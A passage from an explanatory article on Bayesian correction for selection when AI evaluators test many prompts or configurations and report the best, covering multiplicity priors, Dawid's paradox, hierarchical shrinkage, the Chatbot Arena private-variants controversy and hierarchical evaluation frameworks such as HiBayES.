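The right prior depends on the search. "At most one differs" suits a search for one unusually effective wording among many that should make no difference. A prior on the fraction that differ suits a mixture of tools, scaffolds and token budgets, many of which may matter. With 20 configurations, however, a uniform prior on that fraction gives "none differs" a prior probability of only 1/21, so an evaluator who takes that hypothesis seriously should give it more. Evaluators should publish their choice of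 prior with the result, because the difference between 57% and 8% is large.

### Ten real effects among up to 90 false ones

Scott and Berger tested the correction on a simulated data set with 10 variables that affected the outcome. They added 1, 10, 40 or 90 noise variables and counted a variable as found if its posterior probability exceeded 50%.

| Noise variables added | False discoveries, every subset equally likely | False discoveries, every fraction equally likely | Real effects found, every subset equally likely | Real effects found, every fraction equally likely |
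|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The correction kept false discoveries at zero or one, whereas without it they grew in step with the number of noise variables. But it also caused three weaker real effects to be missed, including one whose probability fell from 89% with one noise variable to 5% with 90. When nearly all the candidates were real, the corrected analysis, which puts a prior on the fraction of candidates that are real, found two more of them than the uncorrected analysis did. This is a single data set, so the exact counts would change on repetition, but the pattern follows from the prior odds.

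The correction also changes results on real data. In a model of ozone levels near Los Angeles with 65 candidate terms, it lowered the probability that one of the atmospheric variables belonged in the model from 83% to 42%.

### Fitting the fraction to the same data

Many analysts find the single fraction that makes the data most probable and use it as if they had known it in advance, rather than averaging over all possible fractions. This shortcut is a form of *empirical Bayes*, which fits the prior to the same data the analyst is about to analyze.

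The shortcut corrects for multiplicity, since the fitted fraction shrinks as noise variables are added. In Scott and Berger's simulated data set, it gave at most one false discovery. But it can produce false certainty. If "no variable matters" has a higher marginal likelihood than any other hypothesis, even slightly, the best-fitting fraction is exactly zero. Every other hypothesis then has a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise. If "every variable matters" is slightly more likely than the rest by the same measure, the fitted fraction is one, and the analysis is just as certain that every variable matters.

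The 20 configurations come close to this. The fraction that best fits their scores is 13%, which gives the top configuration a 35% probability of differing. If that configuration had solved 132 tasks instead of 136, the best-fitting fraction would have been zero, and the analysis would have concluded with certainty that no configuration differs. Averaging over the fractions would instead have given the top configuration a 38% probability of differing. The best-fitting fraction would have been zero even though "only the top configuration differs" would still have fitted better than "none differs", with a Bayes factor of 1.6. With independent noise, the best-fitting fraction is zero whenever the candidates' Bayes factors average less than 1.

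Scott and Berger measured how often this occurs by simulating 75,000 data sets with 14 candidate variables. The fitted fraction was exactly zero or one in almost 15% of cases with 60 observations per data set, and in 16% with 16 observations, so additional data barely helped. When real effects were rare, the shortcut's probabilities were slightly closer on average to those of an analyst who knew the true fraction. The full average was closer in the typical data set, but its errors were larger when it missed. With 20 configurations, the full average takes less than a second to compute, so there is little reason to accept the shortcut's risk of collapse.

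### Which candidates count

All these corrections need a list of candidates, and the list is often longer than the published table.

The number of configurations tried should include unpublished runs. If an evaluator runs 20 configurations but publishes only the best five, dividing the Bayes factor of 3.5 by five instead of 20 gives odds of 0.69 for the top configuration, which is four times too high. An abandoned run also counts if the evaluator would have continued and reported it after a more promising start.

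Configurations are harder to count when the search adapts to its results. Suppose an evaluator tests a prompt, studies the failures and writes a new prompt in response, and does this four times, for a total of five prompts. If each set of failures could have suggested any of three rewrites, the search could have reached 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 prompts, and which five were run depended on the results on these particular tasks. With fresh tasks in every round, the luck in each new score would be independent of the earlier choices, and counting the five runs would be enough. On a fixed task set, each rewrite can fit the peculiarities of the tasks a little more closely, as in Hu and Tang's experiments with repeated rewriting.

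Dividing the prior equally among every prompt that such a search could reach is rarely practical. A language model that rewrites prompts could produce so many that no realistic amount of data would overcome the resulting prior odds. The evaluator can instead assign unequal shares. For an endless sequence of increasingly complex hypotheses, Jeffreys suggested prior probabilities that shrink by a constant factor at each step, so that their sum stays finite. Another option, which shrinks more slowly, gives the jth configuration in a planned order a share of 1/(j × (j + 1)). These shares add up to one even if the search never ends, and the 20th configuration gets 1/420. The evaluator has to fix the order before seeing results, so this works for a list of planned configurations but not for prompts that someone writes in response to failures.

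Near-duplicates distort the prior in two ways. Suppose 19 of the 20 configurations are rewordings of one prompt and the twentieth adds web search. An equal split gives the rewordings 95% of the probability that something differs, although web search is the change most likely to matter. It also splits the probability that wording matters into 19 small shares. It is better to divide the prior between kinds of change first and then within each kind. If web search had half the non-null probability, its odds would be its Bayes factor divided by 2 instead of 20.

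If the rewordings are so similar that they must have the same true score, they are repeated runs of one configuration, and the evaluator should pool them. Suppose one of ten such rewordings scores 68% but the ten average 61%. If their noise is independent, the pooled result favors a true score of 60% by about 3 to 1. Publishing only the best of the ten gives the evaluator ten chances at a lucky score, so near-duplicates worsen the winner's curse even when they add no new hypothesis.

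An evaluator with 20 configurations, three metrics and four task subsets could report any of 240 scores. If each were a separate claim with an equal share of the prior, a Bayes factor of 3.5 would give posterior odds of 0.014. That would usually be too harsh, because the scores overlap heavily and many of the claims are effectively the same. Counting only the 20 configurations would be too lenient if the evaluator chose the metric after seeing which one made the winner look best. Naming one metric and one task set in advance avoids the problem and is easier than working out how the 240 scores are related.

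### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Undisclosed candidates became a public controversy in 2025. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private variants of a system there and published the rating of only one.

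The researchers identified the variants by collecting random battles from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. These counts are minimums because they include only variants that appeared in the sample. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own systems compete on the leaderboard.

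"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test of what a developer could gain by submitting a system more than once under different names. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other systems between them. Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine systems between them.

Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied correctly that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by submitting many variants. Each copy's margin of error was about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 22 points on average.

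The two sides disagreed more sharply over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and plotted the highest rating against the number tested. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the gain rises with the number of variants. Arena objected that the original plot used an arbitrary amount of variation between variants, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

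Much of this gap arises because Arena counts only the gain due to luck, not the gain from finding a better variant. Its 11 points are close to what the formula for the best of 50 equal candidates predicts for that many votes. Singh and colleagues were also concerned with fairness between developers. A company that picks the best of 27 variants can outrank a competitor that has generally better systems but submits only one, even if both published ratings are accurate.

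Arena also argued that the bias disappears as visitors cast new votes after the release. If the rating pools these votes, which are free of selection, with the old biased ones, an overstatement of 11 points from 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after 30,000. New votes therefore correct the rating of a popular system well, but they help little in the first days after a launch, when a rating attracts the most attention.

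They also disagreed about whether the practice had been secret. Singh and colleagues called the policy unstated. But under the leaderboard's published policy of March 2024, developers could test unreleased systems anonymously, would receive the results privately and could withdraw a system. However, Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one had left this unclear.

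Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every rating permanently and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither measure. It first proposed that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the rating would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a "preliminary" label on September 18, 2025. The label applies to any system that was tested anonymously before its release, and stays until the system has "enough fresh votes". Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, keeps the label and states that all developers may test multiple variants. Developers can still withdraw a system, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants they tried, so readers can tell that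 selection may have occurred but not how much.

Even after a correction for the number of variants tried, Llama 4 Maverick's leaderboard rating would have applied to a system that most users couldn't get. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta had customized the version they tested to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. They then added the publicly released version to the site.

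### When the number tried is unknown

Readers of a published score usually see only the winner. If they know K and the 60% average but none of the other scores, they can still make the correction. Suppose the winner is z standard errors above the average. If all K configurations are equally good, z has the same probability density as in the calculation of the expected best score, namely

K × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(K−1). If exactly one configuration differs and it is the winner, the density is

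f(z) × Φ(z)^(K−1),

where f is the density of the differing configuration's measured score. The ratio of the two is f(z)/φ(z), which is the ordinary Bayes factor, divided by K. The reader of a single selected score therefore arrives at the same odds as the evaluator who has the whole table and divides the prior by K.

If K is unknown, the reader can give each possible value a prior probability. The same two densities then lead to

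odds = Bayes factor / weighted average of K,

where the weight of each K is its prior probability times Φ(z)^(K−1). Suppose a reader thinks the evaluator behind the 68% score is equally likely to have tried 1, 5, 20 or 100 configurations. The weighted average is 18, so the odds that the winner really differs are 0.19. A tempting alternative is to work out the odds for each K and average them, which gives 1.1. That is almost six times too generous, and most of it comes from the possibility that the evaluator tried only one configuration. The mistake is to ignore that a high best score is itself more likely after a long search.

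A reader cannot infer K from the score alone. If all configurations are equally good, a best score of 68% is most probable when K is about 95, but any K from 4 to about 460 makes that score at least a tenth as probable as it is at 95. The same score could also come from an evaluator who tried only one configuration, if that configuration really is better.

It is more useful to calculate how large K, the number of configurations tried, would have to be for the odds to fall to even. The odds are the Bayes factor divided by K, so they are even when K equals the Bayes factor. For an 8-point lead, that takes only three configurations on 200 tasks, about 32 on 400 tasks, and about 4,500 on 800 tasks. A reader who doesn't know K can be fairly confident that nobody ran 4,500 configurations by hand, though an automated search might have.

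A minimum for K also sets an upper limit on the corrected odds. If a developer is known to have tried at least 27 variants, as Singh and colleagues showed for Meta, then a result with a Bayes factor of 3.5 has odds of at most 0.13. The true number of variants may be higher, so a minimum can't show that a strong result survives the correction.

To measure the best score's lead, all of these calculations need the average of the candidates, or at least the score of a default configuration. When a developer publishes a best score with no baseline, readers can't calculate the lead, even if they know exactly how many configurations were tried.

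## Whether a Bayesian estimate of the winner needs correcting

Dividing the prior among the candidates helps an evaluator judge whether the top configuration really differs from the rest, but anyone who plans to use that configuration also needs an estimate of its true score. The measured 68% is probably too high, because the configuration was picked as the best of 20. According to a well-known argument, a Bayesian estimate needs no deduction for this selection.

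### Dawid's argument

The statistician Philip Dawid made this argument in 1994. It begins with the fact that a posterior already takes all the data into account, which here means the whole score table. The table also determines which configuration won, since anyone who has the 20 scores can see which is highest. Learning that configuration 7 won therefore adds nothing to the table, and the posterior for its true score stays the same:

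p(true score | table, configuration 7 won) = p(true score | table).

In that case, an evaluator who named configuration 7 before the test should report the same estimate as one who picked it because it won. García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, quote Dawid's conclusion that "no further adjustment for selection is required".

Classical statisticians reach the opposite conclusion because they judge an estimate by how it would perform across many new datasets generated from the same true scores. By that standard, the best of 20 scores is biased upwards, and an ordinary interval around it misses the true score too often.

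The two approaches can produce identical intervals yet disagree about whether to correct them. If the evaluator uses a flat prior, which treats every true score as equally plausible, the Bayesian 95% interval for the winner runs from 61.2% to 74.8%, the same as the ordinary confidence interval. It is hard to see why this interval should be reliable for a Bayesian if it is unreliable for a classical statistician. Dawid found no fault in the Bayesian logic but thought the priors in common use were often unreasonable.

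### Why the estimate is right on average

Dawid's conclusion has a short proof, which also shows what it requires. Let θ_i be the true score of configuration i, let y be the score table, and let m_i(y) be the posterior mean of θ_i. The evaluator picks configuration J(y) by some rule that uses only the table. For any one table, J is a particular number, such as 7, so the average of θ_J given that table is m_7(y), which is the estimate the evaluator reports. The error therefore averages zero for every table, and it must also average zero over all tables:

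E[θ_J − m_J(y)] = E[ E[θ_J − m_J(y) | y] ] = 0.

The proof works for any selection rule, including "take the highest score" and "take the third highest". The same reasoning shows that 95% posterior intervals contain the selected configuration's true score 95% of the time.

This holds only if the true scores come from the evaluator's prior. "On average" means over many searches, each with 20 new true scores from that prior, rather than over many tests of the same 20 configurations.

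Senn's 2008 paper *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* illustrated the result with simulated drug experiments. Each run had ten drugs, with true effects drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and measured with a noise variance of 4. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The winners had higher measurements, but drugs with the same measurement had about the same true effect on average in both groups. For each additional unit of measured effect, the true effect rose by an average of 0.19 units for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, compared with a theoretical value of 0.2 for both.

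### The protection comes from the prior

With a normal prior centered on the 60% average, a standard error s and a prior standard deviation t, the posterior mean is

estimate = 60% + t² / (t² + s²) × (score − 60%).

The fraction is the share of a configuration's lead that the evaluator keeps. Pulling an estimate towards the group average like this is called *shrinkage*. It is stronger when the scores are noisy or when the prior assumes little spread between configurations. The table below gives the estimate for the 68% winner under three priors, and shows how far off such estimates would be, on average over many searches of 20 configurations, if the true spread differed from the assumed one.

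| Prior for the true scores | Estimate for the winner | Average error, no true spread | Average error, spread of 2 points | Average error, spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 68.0% | +6.5 | +5.6 | +3.7 |
| Standard deviation of 5 points | 65.4% | +4.4 | +3.2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 2 points | 62.0% | +1.6 | 0 | −4.8 |

A flat prior leaves the full winner's curse in the Bayesian estimate. The estimate would be right on average only if true scores were spread over an enormous range, in which case noise would rarely decide the winner. A prior that is too narrow makes the estimate too low. If the true spread is 5 points and the prior's spread is 2, the estimate is almost 5 points too low, which could matter in a safety evaluation.

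*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) uses a simulation to show that a flat prior can give badly wrong intervals after selection. The simulation generated 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, and added noise to each. A standard test then selected the 932 measurements furthest from zero. With the prior that had generated the true values, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected measurements. With a flat prior, they did so for 95.1% of all measurements but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

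In a comment on Senn's (2013) blog post *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid warned that selection can greatly increase how much a Bayesian result depends on the prior, and that a routine choice of prior may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

### Learning the spread from all 20 scores

A hierarchical model makes the prior less arbitrary by estimating the spread of the true scores from the score table. It treats the true scores as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. In the running example, the measured scores have a variance of 16, and noise accounts for 12 of it. The remaining 4 is the estimated variance of the true scores, which gives them a standard deviation of 2 points and the winner an estimated true score of 62.0%.

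The other 19 configurations thus affect the winner's estimate by showing how much configurations of this kind tend to differ. If they had varied much more, the winner's lead would have been easier to believe.

The 2-point spread is an estimate, and treating it as exact makes the winner's score look more precisely known than it is. If the evaluator instead considers every spread from 0 to 5 points equally likely beforehand and averages over the posterior for the spread, the winner's estimate is still 62.0%, but its standard deviation rises from 1.7 points to 2.3.

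Averaging over the possible spreads also helps when the scores vary less than noise alone would predict. If the 20 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, subtracting the noise variance would leave a negative number. An evaluator who therefore set the spread to zero would estimate every configuration at 60%. With averaging, the estimate for a winner that scored 68% would be 60.9%.

The calculation is sensitive to the noise variance. If the configurations ran on the same tasks and their noise had a correlation of 0.5, only half the noise variance would be specific to each configuration. The same 20 scores would then imply a true variance of 10 instead of 4, and the winner's estimate would be 65.0%.

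When configurations have different numbers of tasks, shrinkage can change their ranking. With a 2-point spread in true scores, a configuration that scored 68% on 50 tasks has an estimated true score of 60.6%, while one that scored 66% on 800 tasks has 63.4%. An evaluator should then choose the second.

### The chosen configuration and the best one in the set

The 62.0% is an estimate for the configuration that won. The highest true score among the 20 is probably higher, because it may belong to another configuration. With a 2-point spread and the factor of 1.87 for the largest of 20 draws, its expected value is

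60% + 1.87 × 2 = 63.7%.

This is an average over many possible score tables, but the table in the example is typical of a 2-point spread, so looking at the scores changes the figure very little. If the other 19 scores are roughly normally distributed, the top scorer has only about a 22% chance of having the highest true score. It is still the best choice, because no other configuration has a higher expected true score.

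A company that will deploy the winning prompt should therefore plan for about 62%, the highest of the 20 posterior means. A safety evaluator who wants to know what the best of these 20 setups can do should use about 63.7%. The evaluator can calculate this figure by drawing a true score for each setup from the posterior many times, recording the highest score in each draw and averaging the results.

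### Shrinkage in place of wider intervals

Some statisticians argue that a hierarchical model makes ordinary corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, point out that such corrections usually widen the intervals without moving their centers. In the running example, a Bonferroni correction would give the winner an interval from 57.5% to 78.5%, still centered on 68%. The hierarchical model with a 2-point spread gives a much narrower interval, from 58.6% to 65.4%, and moves the center to 62%, where the true score probably is.

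Shrinkage also makes differences between configurations less convincing. For two configurations with the same noise and spread, Gelman and colleagues show that

z after shrinkage = ordinary z / √(1 + s²/t²),

where z is the difference divided by its standard error or posterior standard deviation. In the running example the square root is 2. A configuration at 68% and one at 52% are 3.3 standard errors apart before shrinkage and 1.6 afterwards.

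Gelman and colleagues' best-known example comes from an experiment on coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, at eight schools. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. The hierarchical model shrank them to between 5 and 11 points. Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 similar experiments in which the true gains had a standard deviation of 5 points. With the ordinary method, 7% of the comparisons between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the experiments with the ordinary method and in 5% with the hierarchical model.

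The simulation is good evidence for shrinkage when the hierarchical model's assumptions hold. It drew the true gains from a normal distribution, as the model assumed, so it provides little evidence about other cases.

Gelman and colleagues also reject the question that most corrections address. They doubt that two educational programs ever have exactly the same effect, so they worry about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong rather than about wrongly rejecting equality. This approach suits an evaluator who has to estimate the winner's score. It is less suited to testing whether any of 200 rewordings matters at all, because a single normal distribution of true scores doesn't allow for the possibility that exactly one does.

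### Senn's objection to independent priors

In Senn's simulated experiments, the amount of shrinkage did not depend on how many drugs there were or how the other nine performed, because every drug had an independent prior with a known mean and variance. An evaluator who fixes such a prior has in effect already seen an unlimited number of true scores, so another 19 noisy scores add no information.

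A fixed prior can produce strange estimates. Suppose an evaluator fixes a prior centered on 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other 19 configurations then average 66%. The estimate for the 68% winner would still be 62.0%, although nearly every configuration scored higher. If the evaluator instead treats the group average as unknown and estimates it from all 20 scores, it comes to 66.1%, and the winner's estimate rises to 66.6%.

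Senn recommends a hierarchical prior of this kind, in which the drugs belong to a class with its own unknown average. The number of drugs and their results then affect the winner's estimate. Once the analysis includes all the results, however, knowing that a drug ranked highest does not change its estimate. Dawid's argument therefore still holds under the hierarchical prior. The argument had looked wrong because, without such a prior, the other results in a search over 200 configurations would have no effect on the winner's estimate.

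It also requires the evaluator to decide how much of the prior uncertainty concerns the whole class and how much concerns individual members. Senn shows that this choice can move the winner's estimate either up or down. Because twenty configurations from one search provide only one class average, the evaluator needs earlier evaluations to estimate how much such averages vary.

### When selection does change the posterior

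Yekutieli argues that whether Dawid's conclusion holds depends on how selection produces the results that people see. Suppose a developer writes 20 new prompts for every AI system it tests and publishes the winner each time. Weak prompts rarely win, so few are published. In this case, which Yekutieli calls "random", the ordinary posterior is right on average.

Now suppose that every prompt has a team that keeps testing it on new tasks until it reaches a target score, and then publishes only that last result. Every prompt eventually appears, however weak, and the weak ones appear only with very lucky scores. This is the "fixed" case, and the posterior must allow for selection:

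posterior ∝ prior × likelihood / probability of being selected given the true score.

Yekutieli gives an example with students whose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An exam measures ability with noise of the same size, and colleges admit anyone who scores above 0. A college professor who sees a student with a score of 1 should estimate an ability of 0.5. A schoolteacher who must make a prediction for every student, based only on scores high enough for admission, should estimate 0.10 from the same score. Both use the same prior, but weak students make up a larger share of the teacher's predictions.

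Applying the second formula to an ordinary search would correct the estimate twice. In the running example, suppose the runner-up scored 66%, so the winner had to score higher to be selected. With a 2-point prior, the formula would lower the winner's estimate from 62.0% to about 60.2%. That is too low for a search over 20 new prompts, because the prior already accounts for how rarely weak prompts win.

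Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, reply that the choice between "random" and "fixed" is partly arbitrary, and they recommend the correction as insurance against a wrong prior. In their simulation, an analyst took a second measurement of a quantity only if the first was high. Averaged over the prior, 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time without the correction and 89% with it, and the corrected intervals were only about 6% wider. But when the true value was low, the uncorrected intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time, while the corrected ones still contained it close to 90% of the time.

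Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also conditions the posterior on selection, and observes that the resulting change in the likelihood can be treated as a change in the prior. Dividing by the probability of selection has the same effect as using a prior that gives more weight to configurations that were unlikely to win. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which collection of true scores the estimate should be right for. For a single search with all 20 scores available, the uncorrected hierarchical estimate seems the better default.

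The correction does not make a flat prior reliable either. In one of Yekutieli's examples, a measurement of 3.40 with a noise standard deviation of 1 is reported only because it exceeded 3.111. With a flat prior and the correction, the estimate is −2.87 and the 95% interval runs from −15.41 to 3.91. Very low true values would almost never produce a measurement above the threshold, but any that they did produce would usually be only just above it, as this one is. García Rasines and Young (2026) prove in *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* that larger samples need not solve this problem. Under selection, the posterior from an ordinary prior comes to resemble one from a flat prior, which is often unreliable when selection favors results in one direction, as choosing the highest score does.

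### Stopping early and information outside the data

Dawid's argument requires that selection depend only on the data in the analysis. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, examine the case where it may depend on something else. They imagine two researchers who run the same medical trial. One always collects ten observations, while the other would have stopped after five if the average had been above a threshold. It was not, so both end up with the same ten observations.

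In the usual Bayesian analysis, both researchers reach the same estimate, which is 0.89 in a simulated example with a true effect of 2. Their estimates differ if the threshold is related to the true effect, for example because people who expect a strong treatment set a higher threshold. Continuing the trial is then evidence of a high threshold and so of a strong effect, which raises the second researcher's estimate to 1.62. The example assumes a very close relationship, in which the threshold is almost always within 0.2 of the true effect minus 0.5, and a looser relationship would change the estimate less.

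Evaluators face a similar problem when they stop tuning at a target score. They can ignore the target when computing the posterior if they chose it without any special knowledge of the true score. But a target based on a developer's private test results carries information about the true score, and those results belong in the prior.

The claim that Bayesian inference ignores stopping rules is therefore too broad. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) argues that the results behind this claim don't cover most of what people mean by p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired answer. Kristensen and Parner describe a case outside those results, in which a researcher finishes a study, finds the point at which the running average was highest and discards all later data. An evaluator who ran 200 tasks and reported only the first 120 because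 the average score peaked there would be doing the same.

### Exchangeable configurations

The hierarchical model treats the configurations as *exchangeable*, which means that before seeing the scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect any one of them to do better than another. This may be true of twenty rewordings of a prompt, but not if one of them is replaced by a scaffold with web search.

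Suppose the 68% winner is the configuration with web search. The 19 rewordings average 59.6%, and the simple model pulls the winner's estimate down towards that average, to 62.0%. But if earlier evaluations suggest that web search adds about 5 points on tasks like these, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the prior for this configuration should be centered on 64.6%, which raises its estimate to 66.9%. Including the web search configuration also distorts the estimates for the rewordings, because it makes them seem to differ more than they do. Without it, the estimated true spread of the rewordings falls from 2 points to about 1.1.

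The remedy is to include the known differences in the statistical model. Gelman and colleagues did this for a childhood program's effects on eight cognitive tests. They let the effect depend on the child's age at the test and on whether the test measured verbal skills, and treated only the remaining differences between tests as exchangeable. They also warn against treating all combinations of several factors as members of a single group. Four prompts under five scaffolds make 20 configurations, but two that share a scaffold probably have more similar true scores than two that share neither prompt nor scaffold.

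Prompts that someone writes in response to earlier failures are not exchangeable either, because later versions may be better than earlier ones.

### The tails of the prior

Under a normal prior, very good configurations are extremely rare, but twenty noisy scores can't confirm that they are. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, estimates that checking the shape of such a prior would take dozens of true effects, and perhaps thousands.

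The shape of the prior matters most when the winner is far ahead. For example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points has a different shape from a prior in which 95% of configurations have a standard deviation of 0.9 points and the other 5% have one of 8, even though the overall standard deviation is about the same.

| Winner's measured score | Estimate with normal prior | Estimate with a few large differences |
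|---|---|---|
| 68% | 62.0% | 61.4% |
| 76% | 64.0% | 73.3% |

The two priors give nearly the same estimate for the 68% winner. For a 76% winner, their estimates differ by more than 9 points, because the second prior allows for a rare configuration that is much better, while the normal prior implies that most of the lead is luck. A search that includes new tools or scaffolds should probably use a prior with *heavier tails*, which gives large differences more probability than a normal distribution does.

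### Scores missing from the table

The hierarchical model also needs the losing configurations' scores. If an evaluator published only the best five of the 20 scores, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, those five would average about 65.2% and be so close together that the model would estimate the true spread as zero. It would then estimate the winner's true score as 65.2% instead of 62.0%. The missing scores would matter less with a prior fixed in advance. If the true scores are independent draws from a known distribution, the winner's posterior is the same with or without the other 19 scores.

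That exception doesn't cover repeated runs of one configuration. Senn describes splitting 200 measurements of a single treatment into ten groups of 20 and using only the group with the highest average. All ten groups share one true value, so the nine missing averages contain information about it. Suppose an evaluator runs one configuration ten times, each time on 200 new tasks, and reports only the best run, which scored 68%. With a prior standard deviation of 5 points, a reader who took it for a single run would estimate a true score of 65.4%, but one who knows it was the best of ten should estimate 62.3%. If the evaluator had published all ten runs, the reader could have used their average without correcting for selection.

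## Bayesian and mixed-effects models now used for AI evaluations

Several institutions now fit hierarchical models to AI test results. Most of this work estimates scores and their uncertainty for configurations fixed in advance. Little of it deals with evaluators who try many configurations and report the best, although some of the models would shrink the best score if the evaluator included every configuration tried.

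### HiBayES and nested results

The most detailed framework is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute. It treats evaluation results as nested, with attempts belonging to tasks, tasks to benchmarks, and benchmarks to domains such as coding. Its statistical models draw the averages at each level from a distribution around the average of the level above, so estimates based on few results are pulled towards their group's average. The models use the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every estimated success rate p between 0 and 100%.

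In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks. Its estimated success rate was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the tasks were reasoning tasks. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, which amounts to weighting them equally. An evaluator could make the same choice without a Bayesian model.

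The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 tasks each. Ordinary t-tests favored GPT-4o on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The hierarchical model gave the same results, since shrinkage makes little difference with this many tasks. On DS-1000, for example, its intervals were 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude.

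Luettgau and colleagues call two systems different if their intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. The test for a difference is cautious, because two independent intervals of equal width separate only when the scores differ by 2.8 standard errors of the difference. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian framework for language models, recommends the same test. The test for equivalence is unsafe, because a system tested on very few tasks has a wide interval that can contain almost any narrower one. If one system solves 13 of 20 tasks and another solves 1,800 of 3,000, their intervals are about 43–82% and 58–62%. The two systems would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first could easily be 15 points better or worse.

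### A model of reasoning effort

The third HiBayES example is the closest to a comparison of configurations. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The systems o1 and o3-mini ran at four levels of reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview ran only without reasoning. There were 11,650 attempts in total, with about ten per task for each system and setting. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved, so Luettgau and colleagues chose a *beta-binomial* model, which allows success rates to cluster near 0 and 1:

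solved ~ Binomial(n, θ)

θ ~ Beta(p × φ, (1 − p) × φ)

log-odds of p = a + d + g × effort + h

The symbol "~" means "is drawn from". The priors in the table below use *half-normal* distributions, which are the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero.

| Term | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| n | Attempts by one system at one task with one effort setting | None, since n is known |
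| θ | Success rate for that combination | Beta distribution around p |
| φ | How closely θ stays to p | Gamma distribution with a mean of 10 |
| a | Ability of the system | Spread between systems half-normal, scale 0.5 |
| d | Effect of the difficulty level (easy, medium or hard) | Spread between levels half-normal, scale 0.1 |
| g | Gain from one step up in effort, for each system and difficulty level | Normal around 0, standard deviation 1, plus a small extra spread |
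| h | Effect of the individual task | Spread between tasks half-normal, scale 0.5 |

The term φ keeps the model from counting repeated attempts at the same task as independent evidence. If φ is 1, the success rates cluster near 0 and 1, and ten attempts at one task give about as much information about p as 1.8 independent attempts, whereas an ordinary binomial model would treat them as ten.

The estimates of g were clearly positive for o3-mini at every difficulty level, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. These estimates show whether more reasoning helps on average, not which setting is best, because the model treats effort as a number that rises in equal steps, so a positive g always makes the highest effort the best. To discover that medium effort beats high effort, an evaluator would need a separate term for each setting.

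Luettgau and colleagues compared this beta-binomial model with two binomial models, one with the same terms and one without reasoning effort. The beta-binomial model had the best predictive score, which they take as evidence that effort matters. But it differs from the model without effort in both its distribution and its effort term, and the comparison included no beta-binomial model without effort to separate the two. The estimates of g are therefore better evidence for an effect of reasoning than the comparison is.

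### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on a benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is the true accuracy over all similar questions.

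Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, which is measured on a fixed set of questions and so has no uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

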